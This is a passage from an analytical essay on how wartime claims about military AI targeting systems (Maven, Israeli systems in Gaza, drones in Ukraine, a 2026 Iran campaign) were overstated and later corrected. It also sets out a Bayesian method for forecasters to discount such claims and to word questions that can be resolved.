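*The speaker sells or commands the system.* Karp had a commercial interest in claiming a high share of Ukraine's targeting for Palantir, and in 2026 he conceded that he could not see what the Ukrainians were doing with their own code. Start-ups may be under more pressure than Palantir. According to Tech Policy Press' *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War*, their investors usually want progress within 18 to 24 months, but armies buy slowly, so start-ups have to overpromise to win their next funding round. Governments sell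 weapons too. Jewish Currents (2025) reports that Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, called the growth in arms exports a direct result of the army's successes in Gaza and elsewhere. He was talking about weapons in general, but a government that believes its wars help sell weapons has a reason to present those wars as triumphs of technology.

People can overstate what a technology will do without being dishonest. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, partly blames motivated reasoning, in which people ask "Can I believe this?" about welcome news and "Must I believe this?" about unwelcome news. It also blames the "can-do" culture of the US military. The US Army cancelled its Future Combat System after spending at least $19 billion, and a RAND study found that managers had felt they must stay positive to keep people motivated. *Military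 AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) suggests that policymakers who cannot judge a system may also overestimate it for fear of investing too little.

*Output is easier to count than effect.* By the tenth day of the Iran war, the United States had announced more than 5,500 strikes. Nine months later, no published analysis shows how much AI-supported strikes reduced Iran's attacks. Even counts can mislead, because the speaker chooses what to compare them with. By Kohavi's 2023 figures, Israel's targeting directorate was 730 times as fast as the old method. In a remark reported in The Cairo Review's *Gaza*, he said the army could now identify as many targets in a month as it once had in a year, which is 12 times as fast.

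When military programmes are secret, favourable facts come out first. The public learned in 2017 that Maven had reached about 80 per cent accuracy in a trial, but learned only in 2026 that analysts in Somalia had stopped using the software. Leaks can reverse this bias, as in Gaza, where within months intelligence officers described lowered standards.

*The enemy adapts.* Ignatius and Karp made their claims within the first year of the full-scale war in Ukraine. By the spring of 2024, Russian jamming had at times sent even American guided rockets off course. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* warns of the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that one new weapon will give a lasting advantage. In the early 1970s the United States fitted missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets, and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird saw these warheads as the last frontier of American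 nuclear advantage. The Soviet Union soon built similar warheads and put them on larger missiles.

*AI gets the credit for other things.* *The First AI War*, an article from the Indian defence institute IDSA written in the first weeks of the Iran war, attributes the strike that killed Khamenei to "methodical use of AI and cyber espionage". By its account, hacked cameras in Tehran had sent video to Israel for years, and software then searched the video for patterns. The software therefore depended on the hacking for most of its material.

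The pace of the strikes also suggests that planning before the war mattered a great deal. IDSA reports almost 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. If the first day's total was only a little over 1,000, the second 12 hours added about 100, and the next nine days averaged about 500 a day. One would expect such a burst from a list prepared in advance, although AI may have helped to prepare it. Wired-Gov's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026) aims to clear up misunderstandings about AI in these strikes, yet it calls the tempo "unachievable by humans alone". Nobody has tested that claim, and planners without Maven may have managed half as many targets on the first day in Iraq in 2003.

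### Errors in the other direction

Armies also used AI without saying so. AI's part in the 2019 strike at Barisha became public in 2026. A smaller case is Fire Factory, which analyses data to plan air strikes quickly. Noah Sylvia, the RUSI analyst who had doubted the first reports on Habsora, writes in *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (2025) that the system made its combat debut in Gaza in 2021. Ahronheim did not include it among the three programs named in the article that announced the first AI war. Planning software could have affected the pace of the strikes more directly than software that recommends targets.

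Even a careful sceptic like Sylvia had little direct evidence to go on. In his first article for RUSI, he thought that Habsora, as reported, would be "miles beyond" any comparable system in any army. By 2025 he thought it clear that the Israeli army was using AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than make it more precise. The army had still not let outsiders examine the systems, so his change of mind rested on reporting and the number of strikes.

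Some doubts about new military technologies are justified at first but later prove wrong. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* uses GPS to illustrate Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. In 1977 government auditors criticised the GPS project because nobody had formally established that users needed it, and in 1991 portable receivers still weighed eight kilograms. Almost every mobile US platform now depends on GPS. Maven has followed a similar course. Analysts at one airbase ignored it, but it later became central to the 2026 campaign against Iran.

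Critics also blamed AI before there was evidence. In March 2026 IDSA wrote that AI-driven identification had "likely" failed to recognise the school at Minab as a separate building. The claim was partly right. Officials later told Bloomberg that staff had relied too much on Maven, but the underlying mistake was an outdated database entry.

IDSA had much less reason to list a friendly-fire incident among the harms of delegating decisions to machines. A piloted Kuwaiti F/A-18 had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, and the article gives no evidence that AI played any part.

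When the Bloomberg findings came out in September, some headlines named only one of several causes, AI. The text of *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) also lists outdated intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) puts AI first in its headline, but the article describes the outdated intelligence record as the basic problem.

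Many critics assume that people will approve whatever the computer recommends, a tendency called automation bias. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross found no evidence of it in an experiment in which participants decided whether to approve strikes. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, especially if many bystanders might die, but more detailed information closed the gap.

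This is one study, and people in an experiment do not face an enemy or a demand for 1,000 targets in a day. It still helps interpret the reports from Gaza, where officers described themselves as rubber stamps. They may have approved the recommendations because their commanders had lowered the standard, rather than because they trusted the machine too much. At Minab, over-reliance on the software does seem to have been part of the cause.

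### Research on hype and trust

Ash Rossiter, who studies military innovation, defines hype as excessive expectations about the near-term impact of a new technology. RAND considers current methods for measuring hype insufficient for making policy. Most research therefore describes how people promote AI without measuring how much they exaggerate.

*Demonstrating the Future of War* (Vanderborght and Nadibaidze, 2025) examines the promotional videos of Palantir and Anduril, an American maker of drones and military software. The videos show neither civilians nor the destruction of civilian objects. They present AI as a strategic necessity for Western armies, and company leaders also call adopting it a moral duty. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, told a TED audience in April 2025 that AI "increases precision" and "reduces collateral damage". The paper is a close reading of two companies' material,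 so it provides little evidence of how many buyers believe the message.

Armies rely more on interviews. Eyal Zamir, then the top official in Israel's defence ministry, called AI a "complete game-changer", according to Vision of Humanity. The press can stretch an army's claim. In the text that War Defence News reprinted in 2021, the intelligence officer called the operation a "first-of-its-kind campaign for the IDF", which is a claim about one army. The Jerusalem Post called it the world's first AI war in its headline.

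Studies disagree about how common such stretching is in the press. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study of British media that found nearly 60 per cent of articles on AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found mostly cautious coverage in three leading US dailies, though it became more positive when only developers or vendors were talking about their own tools.

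The two results are compatible because they cover different countries, years and measures. Both concern AI in general, but the finding about vendors probably matters most for war reporting, because in the first days of a war the army and its suppliers are often the only people who can describe a system.

Al Jazeera Journalism Review's *Anthropomorphising AI in War* looked at more than 100 headlines from North American outlets and found many that describe algorithms as if they were people. One was a question about whether AI was deciding whom America bombs. A producer at the Toronto Star said newsrooms tend to write headlines "that will get engagement, not accuracy per se". The article does not report what share of the headlines did this, so it cannot show how common the habit is.

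Jalal Abukhater, of a Palestinian digital rights group, objects to calling the Iran war the first AI war because, he says, algorithmic technology had already been used in Libya. He is right that Iran wasn't the first, but Libya is one of the least certain precedents.

Critics can also spread an army's claims. Truthout's *Israel Is Already Weaponizing AI, but Not in the Ways It Claims* complains that the only source for one critical article about the Israeli army's AI was the army.

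*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 conjoint experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In a conjoint experiment, people judge descriptions whose features vary at random, which shows which features matter. The officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a particular combination of technical, operational and oversight conditions.

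Gombar (2025), in *Digital Media and Public Perception*, surveyed 255 people about war reporting and found that those who followed the news often were more sceptical of the media's credibility. The survey cannot show whether following the news makes people sceptical or sceptics follow it more. It also had no questions about AI, and a reader who distrusts the press in general may still believe a striking figure about targets.

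### How long corrections took

The next table pairs a prominent early claim from each case with the first substantial finding from a source independent of the speaker. Not every finding settled whether the claim was true.

| Case | Early claim | First independent finding | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | December 2017: about 80 per cent accurate | 2026: Manson's book | About 8 years |
| Libya | May 2021: a drone chose its own targets | None | Over 5½ years so far |
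| Gaza 2021 | May 2021: the first AI war | December 2024: Washington Post interviews | 3 years 7 months |
| Gaza from 2023 | November 2023: minimal harm to bystanders | December 2023: reporting on Habsora | About 1 month |
| Ukraine, software | December 2022: the algorithm tipped the balance | April 2024: Sanger's reporting | 16 months |
| Ukraine, drones | March 2022: fears about Russia's AI drone | Later in 2022: Allen's analysis | Under a year |
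| Iran | March 2026: AI helps leaders decide better | September 2026: Bloomberg on Minab | About 6 months |

The median is 16 months and won't change however long the Libya case takes. It is close to the 19 months between Bush's speech about the Patriot and the GAO's report. The median is a rough guide, because there are only seven cases and some freedom in choosing which claim to date.

Corrections came quickly when Allen could rely on public press releases and when, in Gaza, people inside the army talked to reporters. Those that depended on classified facts took longer. The speed can also vary within one war. Israeli reporters learned within days that the 2021 strike on the Metro had killed few fighters, but it took more than three years for the Washington Post to report in detail on how the army had used AI.

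A fast correction can also be wrong. Semafor reported 18 days after the Minab strike that AI was not to blame, and six months later officials involved in the Pentagon's review contradicted part of that conclusion. The official findings are still pending, although investigators began work in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN.

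Corrections also often go unnoticed. *New Precision-Strike Weapons in the Russo-Ukrainian War* observes that the many predictions about new weapons are "rarely held to account" once the weapons reach the battlefield. In a 2025 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe Russia's Lancet as a drone that identifies targets independently, and list it with the Kargu and the Saker Scout among deployed weapons that use AI for targeting. Hambling had reported more than a year earlier that the "target locked" messages were gone from new Lancet videos.

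## How much a forecaster should discount a wartime claim

Independent checks of early claims about AI in war took a median of 16 months to appear, so a forecaster usually has to judge a new claim without them. The procedure below turns that judgement into numbers the forecaster can revise and others can dispute.

1. Write the claim at one level. "AI is winning this war" could be about use, output, effect or outcome, and each needs its own probability. The rewritten claim should include a quantity and a period.
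2. Name the speaker's interest, and estimate how likely this person would be to say the same thing if it were false.
3. Find the reference class, meaning past claims at the same level, and start from their success rate.
4. Update on the evidence, counting each independent source once.
5. Set a date to look again, and decide beforehand what would change the number.

Good forecasters already do much of this. RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* describes the method of Joseph Matveyenko, who had the top accuracy score in one of its small tournaments. He starts with a base rate from historical data, then breaks the problem into parts.

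### Updating on what the speaker said

Suppose that in the second week of a war, a commander says AI has crippled the enemy's missile force. One specific version of this claim might be that strikes that AI made possible cut the enemy's missile launches by at least a quarter in the first month. This is a claim about effect, made by the person who ordered the strikes.

The past cases give only a rough starting probability. Of the eleven early claims about effect and outcome, one held up in part, two failed and eight are still open. The success rate is 9 per cent if the open claims count as failures and 33 per cent if they are excluded. A starting probability of 20 per cent lies between the two.

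Suppose the commander would make this statement with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.5 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. The forecaster converts the starting probability into odds by dividing the chance that the claim is true by the chance that it is false, so 20 per cent becomes 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 1.8 gives new odds of 0.45, which convert back to a probability of 0.45 / 1.45, or 31 per cent.

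Suppose that someone independent of the army, with access to launch data, confirms the claim, and that such a confirmation is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise to 0.45 × 5 = 2.25, a probability of 69 per cent. These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often commanders make such claims when the claims are false.

The likelihood ratio depends on the speaker. An official might make an embarrassing admission with probability 0.3 if it is true and 0.03 if it is false. That ratio of 10 would raise a forecaster's probability that it is true from 20 to 71 per cent. Emil Michael's concession that the Pentagon depended on one AI vendor was evidence of this kind, and much stronger than praise from the vendor would have been.

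Repeated claims can easily mislead a forecaster. If five officers from the same headquarters make the commander's claim and the forecaster multiplies the odds by 1.8 for each, the probability rises from 20 to 83 per cent. But officers who have all read the same briefing would probably repeat it whether or not it was true, so the last four add almost nothing. The same is true of newspapers that quote the same press release.

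### Setting a date to look again

A lack of independent confirmation is evidence against a claim, and it counts for more as time passes. A ratio of 5 for confirmation would fit a 50 per cent chance that it appears by the review date if the claim is true, and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. If none has appeared by then, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.56, which lowers the estimate from 31 per cent to 20. After only one month, the chances of confirmation might be 5 and 1 per cent, so the ratio for a lack of it would be 0.96, which lowers the estimate only to 30 per cent. A first review after sixteen months is reasonable for most claims, which means July 2027 for those made about Iran in March 2026.

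Forecasters should wait longer before judging claims about secret programmes. Ukraine tested quadcopters in "Terminator" mode around mid-2024, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), but the test became public only on 10 June 2026. A forecaster who had closed the question after 16 months would have missed it. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) adds that the drones reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. That claim should still be discounted because its source, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, makes the drones and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting.

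Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, asked experienced forecasters whether the United States or China would build neural networks into its nuclear command systems by 2028. To allow for secrecy, the answer would depend on what was public by 2038. The median forecasts were 20 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China.

One of the forecasters gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States would do it and a 35 per cent chance that the public would find out if it did. The figures for China were 70 and 15 per cent. Multiplying each pair gives a 21 per cent chance that the United States does it and the public finds out, and about 10 per cent for China. China is therefore more likely to do it but about half as likely to be seen doing it. An absence of reports would also be weaker evidence about China. If false reports are impossible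 and nothing has emerged by 2038, this forecaster should lower the American figure from 60 to 49 per cent, but the Chinese one only from 70 to 66.

### Working through the levels

A forecaster can also derive the starting probability from the five levels by estimating how likely each one is, given that the one before it holds. The inputs here are again illustrative.

| Level | Chance, given the level before | Chance that everything so far is true |
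|---|---|---|
| Capability | 95% | 95% |
| Use | 85% | 81% |
| Output | 70% | 57% |
| Effect | 40% | 23% |
| Outcome | 30% | 7% |

Each step looks fairly generous to the speaker, but a claim about effect is still more likely false than true, and a claim about outcome is very unlikely to be true. The result for effect is close to the 20 per cent from the past cases. Starting from 23 per cent, the commander's statement would give 34 per cent and independent confirmation 72 per cent. But the forecaster should not apply the commander's statement again if it was the reason for choosing 85 per cent for use, because that would count it twice.

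Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change | Effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 7% |
| The system certainly works | 24% | 7% |
| The army certainly used it | 28% | 8% |
| It certainly produced more strikes | 40% | 12% |
| Effect, given output, is 60% instead of 40% | 34% | 10% |
| Effect, given output, is 20% instead of 40% | 11% | 3% |
| Outcome, given effect, is 60% instead of 30% | 23% | 14% |

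A flawless demonstration raises the chance that the system had an effect by only one percentage point, because the forecaster already thought it probably worked. Proof that the army used it raises the chance by five points. Most of the uncertainty is about whether extra strikes hurt the enemy, and wartime briefings contain the least evidence about that.

The chain covers only effects that come through additional strikes. The Air Force general who said AI got warnings to cockpits in seconds was describing an effect that involved no extra strikes. For a claim like his, a forecaster should replace the output step with an estimate of how often crews received a warning in time to act on it.

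Splitting a claim this way also helps two people identify where they disagree. One may doubt that the software produced more targets, while the other accepts that it did but doubts that hitting them mattered. In *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, Page (2021) applied this method to the relationship between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. He interviewed 17 people with a professional interest in the subject, broke it into 19 measurable events and trends, and compared their forecasts with those of nearly 400 members of the public. The differences between optimists and pessimists were statistically significant on only three of the 19.

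### Why one discount does not fit every claim

Most forecasts of AI capability were too low, which is a good reason not to halve every claim about military AI, even though many have been inflated.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest to predict AI models' scores on two standard tests. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, forecasters expected the best score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to rise from 44 to 57.1 per cent, but it reached 67.5. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, they had considered the actual result very unlikely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, still guessed too low.

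Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same over the 18 months to October 2026. He counts his own forecast among the underestimates. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94 per cent by September 2026. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers had put the date when AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem at about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

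Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from a survey of 421 people, most of them recruited from an audience that follows AI closely.

| Forecast | Source | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults), end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 88% | 80.9% |
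| Cybench (hacking problems), end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Epoch AI | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem, 2025 | Epoch AI | 2% | 0.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Todd | $90bn | $100bn by July |

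Even the boldest forecasts were not far off. AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put actual progress at roughly 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, and later at about 75 per cent. Todd thinks that company leaders, who have as strong a commercial interest as Palantir, were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

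Halving every claim would make some figures too low and leave others too high. Half of Todd's forecast is 16 per cent, but the actual figure was 94. Halving the pace in AI 2027 gives 50 per cent, which is also too low. But half of Aviv Kohavi's claim that Israeli targeting had become 730 times as fast is 365, still three to seven times what Tal Mimran's estimates imply. Audits of American claims from 1991 and 1999 found overstatements ranging from 1.2 to 22 times, so no single divisor would have corrected them all.

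The two records differ partly because a public score settles a benchmark forecast within a year or two, and because most of the people in these surveys had nothing to sell. Todd also blames two mistakes in his own reasoning. He gave too much weight to the chance that progress would fall back to its slower pre-2024 pace, and he treated gains as additive when they were closer to multiplicative. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent should have suggested a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, not from 10 to 12.

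An AI system can score well on a benchmark and still fail in a war. Maven's recognition of tanks fell by half in snow, and nobody can update a battlefield the way a laboratory updates a test. So the forecasts support only a small discount on claims about what AI will soon be able to do, and they aren't evidence that a particular weapon works.

AI's record outside war shows the same gap between what the technology can do and its broader effects. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though they underestimated what the models could do. But revenue, which measures adoption, grew much faster than people expected. A forecaster can accept that AI spreads quickly and still doubt that it changes much in the short run.

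### Objections to discounting

Seven cases is a very small sample, and only three of the claims about effect and outcome have been settled. One more success would raise their success rate from 33 to 50 per cent, and one more failure would lower it to 25. The forecaster should therefore run the calculation from several starting probabilities. Starting from 10 per cent, the commander's statement raises the probability to 17 per cent and independent confirmation raises it to 50. Starting from 40 per cent, the results are 55 and 86. The forecaster can say little more than that a confirmed claim is at least as likely to be true as false, and that an unconfirmed one probably deserves less than even odds.

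The seven cases are also not independent. Three involve Maven or its successor, and two involve the Israeli army in Gaza. If Palantir's executives tend to overstate what their software does, Ukraine and Iran are partly the same observation made twice. The forecaster should therefore use a wider range for a claim about a system that resembles none of the seven, such as a Chinese one. The overlap matters less for a new claim about Maven, because the old Maven cases are the best guide available.

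Systems improve, so an old case may be a poor guide to a new weapon. Sceptics have a bad record on this point. In June 2025 Stepanenko judged that drones with machine vision were not yet fully AI-enabled. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* has since concluded that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run AI software but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drones. This is much better evidence than anyone had for the Kargu-2 in Libya.

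In May 2025 Metaculus, a site that pools many people's predictions, opened a question on when a G-20 country would field lethal AI weapons that work without human control. The median answer from 17 forecasters was May 2031. If CSIS is right about the V2U, and if using it in combat counts as fielding it, Russia fielded such a weapon years before that date.

But better systems mostly raise the first two numbers in the chain, which were already high. Making capability certain raises the chance of an effect by one point. An objector would need to argue that newer systems change the later steps, for example because drones that need no pilot let an army attack in numbers that no defence can stop. That argument may be right, but it is a claim about effect, so it needs evidence from the fighting rather than from the drone's hardware.

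The most serious objection to discounting wartime claims is that an army that ignores a real change could lose a war. Before 2022, many analysts thought drones would matter little against an army like Russia's, and an army that believed them would have bought too few. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) argue in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that large numbers of cheap drones could allow the United States to deter or defeat a major power with bigger forces.

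A forecaster should estimate the probability that a claim is true separately from the decision about whether to act on it. Suppose preparing for a new weapon costs one unit and being unprepared costs five if the weapon is real. At 23 per cent, the expected loss from doing nothing is 1.15 units, so preparing is worth it even though the claim is probably false. At 7 per cent, the loss would have to be about 15 times the cost of preparing to justify it. A planner who inflates the probability to justify the purchase will have no way of noticing later that the weapon did not work.

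### How existing questions on military AI were worded

A forecasting question resolves when someone applies rules fixed in advance and records the answer. Most existing questions on military AI depend on whether forces used something or whether someone admitted that they did.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021) used the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon and required a statement by someone with authority to speak, so a secret attack would not have counted. According to Page, the crowd in November 2021 gave a 17 per cent chance of such an acknowledgement within a year, compared with 10 per cent among his 17 interviewees. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *U.S. distrust of military/government* reports another crowd forecast of 24 per cent.

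The background notes for that question said that the United Nations had reported the first use of a lethal autonomous drone, in Libya, though they added that it was unclear whether the Kargu-2 had been in autonomous mode. The UN's experts had not reported a first use, so the notes gave forecasters the press version of the story. An administrator eventually voided the question, leaving it without an answer. A later round, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2022), closed in August 2022 and was left awaiting resolution.

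*Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, has stricter rules about sources. It requires a defence ministry's statement, a report from a recognised international body, or investigative reporting by two major news organisations. Systems that only recommend targets do not count, which rules out Claude's role in Iran. The market stood at 11 per cent in March 2026. The confirmation, like the strike, must come by the end of 2026, so a strike that autumn would probably come to light too late to count.

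*Will autonomous drone swarms kill over a thousand soldiers*, another play-money question, is closer to output. It defines a swarm as five or more drones acting together and stood at 42 per cent in September 2025. The question will be cancelled if credible estimates fall on both sides of 1,000 when the war in Ukraine ends, and forecasters should expect such disagreement. *Will a fully autonomous military drone cost less than $1000 by 2028?*, which stood at 66 per cent, concerns capability and price, and does not require the drone to have flown in a war.

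The clearest forecasting question about an effect of AI concerns cyberattacks. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) required a government or major security firm to blame a state. It also set thresholds for disruption, such as an outage of at least two hours. The crowd's final forecast was 4 per cent, and the question resolved no on 1 July 2026.

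It shows that a question about disruption can have clear rules and a firm answer. But it would not have measured what AI contributed, because news reports calling the attack "AI-powered" would have met the condition on AI. An ordinary attack that began with an AI-written email could have counted.

Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Peter Scoblic, whom Page quotes, say that few questions go further because making a question precise enough to resolve rules out the big ones. AI's effect on a war is even harder to put into a precise question, because it depends on what would have happened without the software. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. It lists conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another, among the things still to test.

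### A question that resolves on effect

Since no newspaper can observe the war that would have happened without AI, the question has to name an investigator who could estimate it. For Iran, the GAO is the natural choice, since it audited both the Patriot and the 1991 air campaign. The second of those audits came out more than six years after the war, so the deadline must be distant. Two linked questions work better than one:

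Will the US Government Accountability Office publish, by 31 December 2032, an estimate of how the use of the Maven Smart System changed the number of missiles and drones Iran launched in the first 38 days of the 2026 war? If it does, will its central estimate be a reduction of at least 10 per cent? The estimate must rest on strike and launch records, and statements by Central Command or Palantir do not count by themselves. If the first question resolves no, the second is void.

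Question A is about whether evidence will appear, and B is about what it will show if it does. A single question would resolve "no" whether the GAO found no effect or never looked. If a forecaster gives A 30 per cent and B 40 per cent, the forecast implies a 12 per cent chance of a confirmed effect, an 18 per cent chance of an estimate below the threshold, and a 70 per cent chance that no evidence will appear. Unlike the question on drone swarms, this pair still produces a score if no evidence appears, because A resolves either way.

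The 10 per cent threshold is arbitrary, but without one, a reduction of a single missile would count as success. The question also covers only launches, so other effects, such as the safety of American aircrews, would need separate questions.

A question about harm could resolve in less than six years. For example, a forecaster could ask whether the Pentagon will publish the findings of its inquiry into the Minab school strike by 31 December 2027 and, if so, whether they will list reliance on Maven among the causes. Officials said in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. Because the Pentagon would be judging itself, a "yes" on Maven would deserve a high likelihood ratio and a "no" a much weaker one.
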